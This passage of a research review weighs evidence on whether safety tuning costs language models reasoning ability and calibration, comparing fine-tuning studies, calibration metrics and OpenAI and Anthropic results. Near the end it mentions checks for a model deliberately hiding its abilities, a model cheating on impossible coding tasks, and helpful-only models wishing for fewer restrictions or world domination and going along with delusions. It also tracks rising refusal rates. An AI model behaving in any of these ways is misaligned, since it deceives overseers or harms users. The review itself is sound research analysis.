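| MATH500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 40.5 |

The only large gain in mathematics is the 8B model's rise from 5 to 13 problems on AIME, but its starting score looks too low. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, ran the same untuned model on the same contest four times and got an average of 39.2 percent. From that baseline, the gain would be about four percentage points, or roughly one problem.

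One possible reason for the low score is that Jiang and colleagues had each model answer once, always choosing the most probable next token. Reasoning models tend to get stuck repeating themselves under this method, and Jiang and colleagues penalized repetition only on the coding tests. On MATH500, however, Jiang and colleagues reported the higher score for the untuned 8B model, 86.6 compared with 63.8 for Zhang and colleagues. Differences in how labs test the same model can therefore be larger than most of the effects in dispute.

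The gains on HumanEval aren't good evidence of better reasoning either. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained the same models on the same 40,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which doesn't write a long chain of thought. The 7B model's HumanEval score rose almost as much, to 62.2. Both kinds of training probably made the model present its code in a form the test could run.

The training also differed. Huang and colleagues took only plainly worded harmful requests from SafeChain, whereas more than half of the full dataset (22,112 examples) consists of harmless prompts with helpful answers. They also used a learning rate five times higher and made five passes over the data instead of two. The learning rate may matter a lot. When Zhang and colleagues varied it on the 7B DeepSeek model, reasoning declined markedly at high values, and they chose a rate one-tenth of that used by Huang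 and colleagues. Changing the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 made little difference.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Apart from the AIME scores, both found little change when they trained a DeepSeek model on SafeChain. The clear losses were in s1.1 and LIMO, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test. SafeChain can evidently damage reasoning in some models under some training settings, but the results don't suggest that the loss is the same across models and settings.

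### Three safety datasets

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on each of three datasets of safe reasoning (SafeChain, STAR-1 and R2D-R1). Their results provide a third measurement of SafeChain. The changes in reasoning below are averages over GPQA, MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Safety is the score on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, where 1 is the safest possible.

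| Training data | DeepSeek 7B, reasoning | DeepSeek 7B, safety | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 0.37 | 67.7 | 0.73 |
| STAR-1 | 0.0 | 0.76 | +0.5 | 0.78 |
| SafeChain | −1.8 | 0.37 | −3.0 | 0.49 |
| R2D-R1 | −3.9 | 0.56 | −7.8 | 0.75 |

Training on STAR-1 produced the largest safety gains of the three datasets and no average loss in reasoning. Training on SafeChain lowered reasoning in both models, but one became no safer and the other became considerably less safe. These results suggest that safety itself does not reduce reasoning, because if it did, the safest models should have lost the most.

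The comparison isn't entirely fair to SafeChain and R2D-R1, because STAR-1 is much smaller. With batches of 256, five passes over STAR-1's 1,000 examples update the weights about 20 times, while one pass over SafeChain's 40,000 examples updates them about 156 times. Jia and colleagues made only one pass over the two larger datasets because they had seen longer training substantially damage reasoning. Part of STAR-1's advantage may therefore come from its shorter training, and the losses for the other two would have been worse with more training.

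Jia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning harms reasoning by making the model explore less. They measured how uncertain the model was about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought often changes direction. On AIME problems, training on STAR-1 lowered this uncertainty from 3.12 to 2.73. But the same model's score on AIME 2024 went from 46.3 to 46.9, so the lower uncertainty didn't lead to fewer correct answers.

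The study also tested contrastive pivot optimization, a preference-based method that learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. With the R2D-R1 data, it lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 2.5 points and Qwen3's by 2.8. These losses were smaller than those from imitating the same data, and both models ended up slightly safer. Reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts did better still. Preference tuning may therefore not reproduce the losses in *Safety Tax*, which used only imitation.

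The DPO loss gives another reason. In supervised fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, every example directly raises the probability of a one-sentence thinking section. If a DPO pair had this same thinking section in both the chosen and the rejected response, its tokens would add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel, so the loss would not directly train the model to think less. Training could still change how much the model thinks, but only indirectly, through the shared weights.

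### Refusing or no longer thinking

DirectRefusal trains a model both to refuse harmful requests and to stop thinking after one sentence. No example in the dataset has a longer thinking section, so the model could easily stop thinking early on mathematics problems too.

A reasoning model would also look safer if it stopped thinking. Jiang and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B skip its thinking by inserting an empty thinking section before the answer. Without any training, the share of safe responses on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 50.5% to 99.7%. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a much smaller effect in the same direction in Qwen3, which lets users turn thinking on or off. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes, although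 the increase for the largest model could be due to chance.

Training that only shortened a model's thinking could lower both its mathematics scores and its rate of harmful answers. This would look like a trade-off between safety and reasoning, even if a model could learn to refuse without losing any ability.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating refusal from the loss of thinking. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless prompts answered by DeepSeek-R1. In one version, a short piece of reasoning by GPT-4o preceded each refusal. In another, the thinking section was empty and the refusal was always the same sentence. These are the average scores on MATH500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench:

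| Model | Before | Short reasoning | Empty thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 | 75.3 | 54.4 |

For the two larger models, a few sentences of reasoning prevented most or all of the loss. The 32B model also became much safer with this short reasoning, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% after training with empty thinking. The two smaller models showed no such pattern, and the 8B model did slightly worse with short reasoning.

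The 32B model dropped from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH500 but improved slightly at programming, while Qwen3-14B dropped from 63.9 to 25.9 at programming and barely changed in mathematics. A general loss of reasoning ability should have affected both subjects in each model. The results fit better with the models having started to skip their thinking on some kinds of problem. That would also explain why the 32B model did as badly on MATH500 as on AIME, which is far harder.

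A model can also learn from DirectRefusal itself without losing much reasoning ability. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on it. Training every weight lowered the models' reasoning scores, as it had for Huang and colleagues. LoRA made them about as safe as full training did and preserved most of their accuracy, even though it made twice as many passes over the same refusals.

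Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing requires only a simple change to the weights, while full training makes many unnecessary changes. They restricted LoRA to a rank-one update, the simplest it allows, for each weight matrix it modified, and this was enough to teach the model to refuse. Whatever the exact mechanism, a model can be trained on the refusal texts without a large loss of reasoning ability.

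### The same damage from harmless data

If the loss of thinking explains much of the safety tax, training on harmless data without thinking sections should also harm reasoning. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that fine-tuning smaller models on ordinary non-reasoning data lowered their accuracy, especially in mathematics. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested reasoning models for the same effect and also recorded whether they still produced any thinking.

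They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each training answer included an explanation but had no separate thinking section. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B then produced a complete thinking section only 60% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 80%. It solved 98% of the problems where it produced one, so it solved only about half of the rest. The model still had most of its ability but often failed to use it.

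Twist and colleagues also prevented most of this. Qwen3's standard format marks missing thinking with an empty section, so ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to produce one. When they left the empty section out of the loss and trained on the same chemistry answers, the model kept thinking on nearly all GSM8K problems. Since the answers hadn't changed, the damage had come from training on the empty section.

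The effect varies a lot between models. One of the four, Nemotron-7B, kept thinking on GSM8K whatever the format of the training data. Another, a DeepSeek model based on Llama, lost much of its thinking when the training data left out the thinking section, but none when the data contained an empty one. Twist and colleagues used LoRA and a lower learning rate than Huang and colleagues, so the sizes of the losses aren't comparable. Still, a model can lose reasoning in this way even when its training data contains no refusals.

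This also affects the comparison with helpfulness tuning, because most ordinary helpfulness data, including the helpful half of HH-RLHF, has no thinking sections either. A reasoning model that imitated those answers might also lose accuracy.

### The missing control

Separating the two explanations takes four training runs on the same model with the same settings. *Safety Tax* has two of them:

| | Little or no thinking | Long thinking |
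|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
| Answers to harmless requests | Missing | Missing |

If training on short harmless answers lowered AIME and GPQA scores as much as DirectRefusal did, the content of the refusals would have no extra effect. If DirectRefusal still lowered them more, that would be evidence that refusal itself does some harm. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison with reasoning tests. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax by attributing the whole drop after safety training to safety, which makes the control seem unnecessary.

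The GPT-3.5 answers that Jiang and colleagues used provide a partial substitute. They respond to the same prompts as SafeChain, more than half of which were harmless. Training on these answers cut the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score from 39.3 to 14.5, while SafeChain left it at 39.6. But the GPT-3.5 answers also made the model much safer on StrongReject, with 95.2% safe responses against 53.4%, so less thinking again coincided with stronger safety training.

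Other researchers have run similar controls for different purposes. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared safety data with a control that used the same amount of computation, but measured how often models refused harmless requests, not how well they reasoned. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared refusals with ordinary answers as training targets and measured safety. Its training data had 1,000 different answers but only 1 distinct refusal in one run and 154 in another, and the models trained on refusals began to refuse indiscriminately. The comparison therefore couldn't separate the effects of training on refusals from those of repetitive data.

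The same problem would arise with DirectRefusal, which uses the same one-sentence thinking section in all 1,000 examples. A fair control would need either harmless answers that follow an equally short and repetitive thought, or refusals as varied as the harmless answers.

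## What tuning does to calibration

The claim about safety tuning also covers calibration, which can get worse even if a model's answers don't change. Suppose a model chooses between two options with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If tuning raises its confidence to 97% without changing its choices, the model will get the same score on an accuracy test such as MMLU, but its confidence will be 17 points too high.

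Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. Ten bins are standard, but three are enough for an example with 100 questions:

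| Average confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of questions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.105, so the model's confidence is off by 10.5 points on average.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. It is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Some studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

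### Confidence in numbers and in words

On multiple-choice tests, researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. For written answers, they often ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability it gives to "true" or "yes". They can also have it state its confidence as a percentage or choose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

These methods give very different results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares them on MMLU. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.17 using option probabilities, 0.23 using the probability of "true" and 0.51 using stated percentages. ECEs from studies that used different methods are therefore hard to compare.

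Confidence also depends on the conversation format. Across six models, confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the method, when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer doesn't change the model's weights, so tuning can't fully explain why a deployed assistant is overconfident at a given moment.

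The confidence a model expresses in words can also become miscalibrated separately from its token probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored plain answers 4.0, answers with an expression of certainty 0.8 and hedged answers −1.9. Tuning a model against these scores would train it to leave out expressions of uncertainty, even if its token probabilities still reflected that uncertainty.

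Willingness to answer is separate from calibration. A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, or answer one it knows nothing about. Safety tuning deliberately changes this willingness, which makes calibration harder to compare before and after tuning.

### Probability collapses onto one answer

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in more recent models. Across the six models they compared, the instruction-tuned versions had MMLU accuracy 3.7 points higher on average than the pretrained versions, but their ECE was also higher by 0.13, or by 0.16 with the usual chat format. Developers mix many kinds of data in post-training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety data.

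Xiao and colleagues blame poor calibration on "preference collapse". Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that reflected this would give the preferred response 70% of the probability it assigns to the two, but preference tuning typically pushes the share higher. With DPO, this happens because the dataset may contain the pair only once, with one winner. The loss then doesn't account for the 30% who disagreed, and it keeps falling as the model favors the winner more strongly. Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

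They measured ECE on 2,000 questions from three multiple-choice datasets, using three models tuned with DPO and one, Vicuna, that they list as tuned with RLHF. They then compared two ways of repairing it:

| Model | After preference tuning | With temperature scaling | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
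| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds between options by a single number, the temperature. At a temperature of 2.5, a model that favoured one of two options by 32 to 1 (97%) favours it by only 4 to 1 (80%). The model still favours the same option, so its accuracy doesn't change. This adjustment removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error, which suggests that much of the damage is fairly uniform overconfidence rather than a loss of knowledge.

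The fine-tuning trained the models to give the correct letter on 3,000 other questions from the same datasets. It improved calibration further and slightly raised accuracy in all four models. It also lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data, although temperature scaling did at least as well on it for two models. The models remained about as good at identifying which of two responses people would prefer, so repairing calibration didn't require undoing the preference tuning.

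Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and mention that the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. Their numbers are therefore not typical of preference-tuned models. They also tested only multiple-choice questions. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), chain-of-thought reasoning can harm calibration too, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models.

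*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) provides some independent support for the collapse explanation. Liu measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In a model based on Mistral, entropy fell from 1.18 to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.78 after DPO. Liu also sampled ten answers to each question. All ten were essentially the same on 4% of questions for the Mistral-based model, but on only 0.5% for a model trained with the Tulu 3 recipe. Yet the Tulu model that Xiao and colleagues tested was among their worst calibrated, so a model can evidently be overconfident and still give varied answers.

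### Imitation, reinforcement learning and DPO

More supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration because it penalizes misplaced confidence directly. If a model gives 90% to a kind of answer that is right only 60% of the time in the training data, lowering that probability reduces the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops this into a theory that predicts good calibration after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, on questions like those in the training data. The theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after RLHF or DPO, but doesn't rule it out.

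Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the methods on one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained separate copies with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, using the same questions from seven benchmarks. These are the averages over the benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
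| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, but both methods *lowered* the ECE in their experiment. The starting model was already overconfident because Qwen's developers had used reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration far better than the other two methods, but not how much harm reinforcement learning and DPO would do to a well-calibrated model.

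The DPO copy also shows why ECE isn't enough. On GSM8K, its ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 while its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but was much less useful for spotting wrong solutions.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always help calibration either. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that it generally made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse, especially with longer training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, did more harm than training on conversations written by volunteers. LoRA did less harm than training every weight. When they followed the Alpaca training with RLHF, using GPT-4's rankings of answers, calibration didn't get any worse.

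These results need not contradict each other, because Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of questions they tested, while Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions. The theory predicts good calibration only in the first case. The RLHF result is also weak evidence that preference tuning doesn't harm calibration, because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF step and started from a model whose calibration had already worsened.

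*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) reports that the effect of alignment on calibration also varied with how the researchers extracted confidence and measured the error. Under the strictest combination, which considered the confidence in every option, calibration got worse in all models on all tasks.

### Are safety preferences worse?

None of these comparisons varied which quality the preference data rewarded. Even the DPO pairs that Xie and colleagues used matched a right answer with a wrong or empty one, so they rewarded correctness rather than caution or general usefulness. Together the studies are decent evidence that preference tuning can harm calibration, but they provide no evidence that safety preferences harm it more than other preferences do.

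The closest test is a quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which used a model tuned with the same RLHF procedure as Bai and colleagues. The model looked very miscalibrated at first, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Because the model was tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the experiment can't show which of the two caused the miscalibration.

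As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured calibration after separate helpfulness and harmlessness tuning, so the calibration half of the claim is untested.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. Preference collapse should affect both kinds of tuning, since both use pairs with a single winner. If the collapse gets worse as training separates the winner further from the loser, harmlessness tuning on HH-RLHF might do more damage, because it raised preference accuracy more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But people who rate answers for helpfulness may penalize hedging more than those who rate for harmlessness.

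The test would take little work because Kim and colleagues already have suitable copies of both their models. It would compare each copy's option probabilities on MMLU and ARC-Challenge with the correct answers. Fitting a separate temperature to each copy would then show whether any difference went beyond overall confidence.

### When a model chooses its questions

Refusals can distort such a comparison by changing ECE even when the model's knowledge stays the same. In the example with three bins, suppose the model starts declining the 20 questions on which it was 50% confident. Its ECE rises from 0.105 to 0.131, because those were its best-calibrated answers. If it instead declines the 50 questions on which it was most confident, perhaps because they involve dangerous chemicals, its ECE falls to 0.06.

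Real models show the same effect in both directions. Xie and colleagues published the accuracy and confidence of untuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each tenth of its answers, in order of confidence. If the model had declined the least confident fifth, its figures would have changed as follows:

| Test | ECE, all questions | ECE, after declining a fifth | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, after declining a fifth |
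|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 0.149 | 0.094 | 84% | 91% |
| TriviaQA (trivia, without sources) | 0.255 | 0.272 | 54% | 63% |

On BoolQ, the model's average confidence was at least 94% even for its least certain answers, but only about 60% of them were right. Declining to give those answers removes the largest gaps between its confidence and its accuracy. On TriviaQA, its confidence in its least certain answers was almost zero, and about 19% of them were right. That gap is smaller than its average gap, so declining to give those answers makes the ECE worse.

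Accuracy on answered questions has a similar problem, because leaving out a model's less certain answers can raise it. Liu raised a model's GSM8K accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2% just by keeping the half of its answers with the lowest entropy. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that OLMo-32B refused sensitive questions about culture more often at each stage of post-training, while its accuracy on those it answered improved. The paper interprets this as evidence that tuning blocks access to knowledge without erasing it. That may be right, but accuracy would also have improved if the model had mostly refused questions it would have got wrong.

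Training a model to admit ignorance can also interact with safety training, and the order of the two can matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful questions and questions they couldn't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general capability and the correctness of factual answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

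Multiple-choice tests can get an answer to every question, but they can also hide refusals. Researchers often rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to one. If a model puts 90% of its probability on starting a refusal and 8% on A, with the remaining 2% spread over the other letters, rescaling gives A a confidence of 80%. This is a reasonable way to check what the model knows, but a user would usually get a refusal. To compare calibration in use, researchers would need to score both tuned copies on the questions that both answer, and report how many questions each declines.

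## Evidence from large training runs and released models

The largest losses in reasoning so far came from experiments in which researchers trained a finished model almost entirely on safety data. AI companies usually mix such data with mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. A model that continues to train on mathematics during safety tuning is less likely to forget it, so the losses in small open models may not occur in large training runs.

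### Larger models lost less

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used the HH-RLHF preference data to train some models for helpfulness alone and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness. People who tried to provoke harmful responses succeeded far more easily with the models trained only for helpfulness. The models trained for both were much less harmful and still very helpful.

The benchmark averages for the models trained for both helpfulness and safety cover seven tests, including MMLU, trivia, common-sense sentence completion and grade-school science. Small models did much worse after tuning. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also included a few solved examples.

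Solved examples in the prompt show an untuned model what kind of answer a test expects. Tuning improved the large models' results only when the prompt had no such examples, so it probably helped them work out what a question was asking for rather than making them better at answering it. Models already trained on code also got better at writing Python after the same kind of tuning, and Bai and colleagues suggest this was probably because the models followed instructions better.

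None of the seven tests requires a written solution in several steps, so a drop like Llama's eight points on GSM8K could have gone unnoticed. The averages also combine the effects of the two goals, so a gain from helpfulness training could hide a loss from harmlessness training.

Bai and colleagues thought that larger models did better partly because they forget less when fine-tuned. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. That applies to the direct comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, most of which used models of seven or eight billion parameters. But size doesn't always protect a model. The reasoning model s1.1-32B lost 31 points after training on DirectRefusal, even though it is more than twice the size of the smaller model that improved here.

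### Replacing 5% of the training mix

A recent experiment at OpenAI isolates the effect of alignment data within a larger mix. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. One copy trained only on a standard mix of data. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mix with conversations that rewarded 15 "beneficial traits", such as honesty, openness to correction and care over irreversible risks. Roughly, the second copy's training maximized

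$$0.95\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{standard}}]+0.05\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{traits}}]$$

where each $r$ is the reward on that part of the data. If learning the traits made the model worse at the standard tasks, the first term would fall, and it has 19 times the weight of the second. Training on safety data alone has no such term.

A language model wrote the conversations by combining a trait with one of twelve subject areas, such as health, law or engineering. Some scenarios call for introducing a risky firmware update in stages, and others for correcting an unsupported medical claim. The researchers steered the language model towards situations that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would handle well. Because the reward is for good conduct in general rather than for refusing, the results may not hold for data that mainly teach a model to refuse.

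These are the capability scores at the end of training, in percent:

| Test | Standard data only | With 5% trait data | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (a mathematics contest) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (realistic software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

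The copy with trait data scored higher on all four tests, and the gains were clear on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro. The contest result is less certain, but the low end of its interval is a loss of only about one point. Losses similar in size to those in *Safety Tax* would have been obvious.

The gains are surprisingly large for a 5% change in the data. Practice at telling measured results from assumed ones might help with science and engineering. But the intervals appear to leave out chance differences between training runs. If otherwise identical runs often differ by five points, a real loss of two or three points could go undetected here.

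The 5% was enough to affect the model, so its small size doesn't explain the lack of a loss. The model's score on new trait scenarios rose from 0.41 to 0.61, and it did better than the other copy on 44 of 53 independent tests, most of which measured honesty, safety and similar qualities. When Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% to conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including a set of impossible coding tasks on which it cheated less often.

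The trait training also made the model refuse more often. It refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard copy, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Training that doesn't aim at refusal can therefore increase it, though in this case the reasoning scores rose as well.

One control in the study comes close to the comparison needed to test the claim. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. The prompts were therefore identical, unlike those in the two parts of HH-RLHF. The helpfulness reward produced no significant improvement on any of ten alignment and health tests, while the trait reward improved seven. However, their table of capability scores covers only the standard copy and the trait-trained one.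 The helpfulness-trained copy's scores on GPQA and HMMT would be better evidence on the claim than most published evidence, at least for this broad kind of alignment training.

### Safe completions instead of refusals

OpenAI has also changed how it trains its models to handle harmful requests. It used to train them either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes a model too sensitive to wording. In their example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks charge from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

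The replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains a model to give the most helpful answer that its content policy allows. A first stage of supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to consult the policy in its reasoning and then do one of three things: answer directly, give only general and safe information, or decline and suggest alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the response for safety ($s$) and another for helpfulness ($h$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

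$$r=h\cdot s$$

Suppose a user asks for something that the policy forbids. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness gets 0.1. A refusal that also explains the problem and suggests a lawful alternative might score 0.5 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.5. If the reward depended only on whether the model correctly refused, both refusals would get the same reward, and training would not favor the more helpful one.

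Multiplying the scores still lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness. A response with a mild violation might score 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, which gives 0.54, higher than the safe alternative's score.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They gave both the same amount of safety training and the same other data, but trained one on refusals and the other on safe completions. They then gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the responses.

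The safe-completion model was safer than the other model on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though these extra failures were probably less serious. Among safe responses, its helpfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 4, was slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1, so much of the gain on malicious prompts came from responses that did more than refuse.

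The grading scale resembles the training reward, so an independent check is useful. Yuan and colleagues had people compare the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, with the rest tied.

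A model can therefore be much more helpful without being less safe if developers change what counts as a safe response. But "helpful" here describes responses to sensitive requests. Yuan and colleagues report no tests of mathematics, science or general reasoning, so it's unclear whether refusal training had harmed those skills or whether safe completions would have preserved them. They had two otherwise matched models, and running both on GPQA and AIME would have shown whether training on refusals harms reasoning more than training on safe completions does.

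In another comparison, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3. But the two models differ in architecture, training data and overall ability, so the improvement can't all be attributed to training on safe completions.

### Capability scores for "helpful-only" models

AI companies also make versions of their models without harmlessness training, often called "helpful-only" models. They use these versions to test for dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to discuss a virus may still be able to explain how to make one. Comparing the reasoning scores of a helpful-only model with those of its safety-trained counterpart might seem an easy way to measure how much reasoning ability a leading model loses through safety training.

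Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes automated tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on several snapshots, or copies of the model saved during training. Some snapshots had broad safety training and others were helpful-only. For each test, Anthropic published the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but it doesn't let readers compare the safety-trained and helpful-only versions.

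Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for slower tests with human participants, and described the snapshot's risk-relevant capabilities as "comparable" to those of the released model. This is some indirect evidence against a large loss from safety training, but Anthropic gives no side-by-side scores, and the comparison covers only a narrow set of skills.

Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model had got worse during training, in case it was deliberately hiding its abilities. Among about 200 tasks related to dangerous capabilities, it found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. On three of these, the later snapshots still had the ability but scored poorly because they often refused. The helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly. On two other tasks, the model very rarely refused, and Anthropic couldn't fully explain why performance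 fell.

Eight drops out of 200 don't suggest a widespread loss of ability, but the search was designed to find large drops. A task counted only if the 30th percentile of an earlier snapshot's scores was above the 70th percentile of a later one's. Safety training could have lowered every score by a point or two without meeting this criterion, and further training on other skills could have offset a larger loss.

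Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, again reports the highest score on each automated chemical and biological test across several snapshots and a helpful-only version. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its other scores are for the final model with its safeguards. These cards therefore show how capable the released models are, but not how much reasoning ability they would have had without safety training.

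### Side effects of helpful-only training

Even if scores for both versions were available, comparing them would not isolate the effect of safety training, because the helpful-only version also receives training of its own. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o. Its researchers removed safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then used a reward model to train the model to answer every query. Other developers start from a safety-trained model and train it to stop refusing.

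In 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme studied the side effects of helpful-only training. They tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two modified Qwen models. One Qwen model, Jinx, often suggested dangerous or criminal acts and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally wished for fewer restrictions, while the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. Most of the models went along with users' delusions. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret after complying with a harmful request, which suggests that the training had changed their behaviour without giving them a consistent character.

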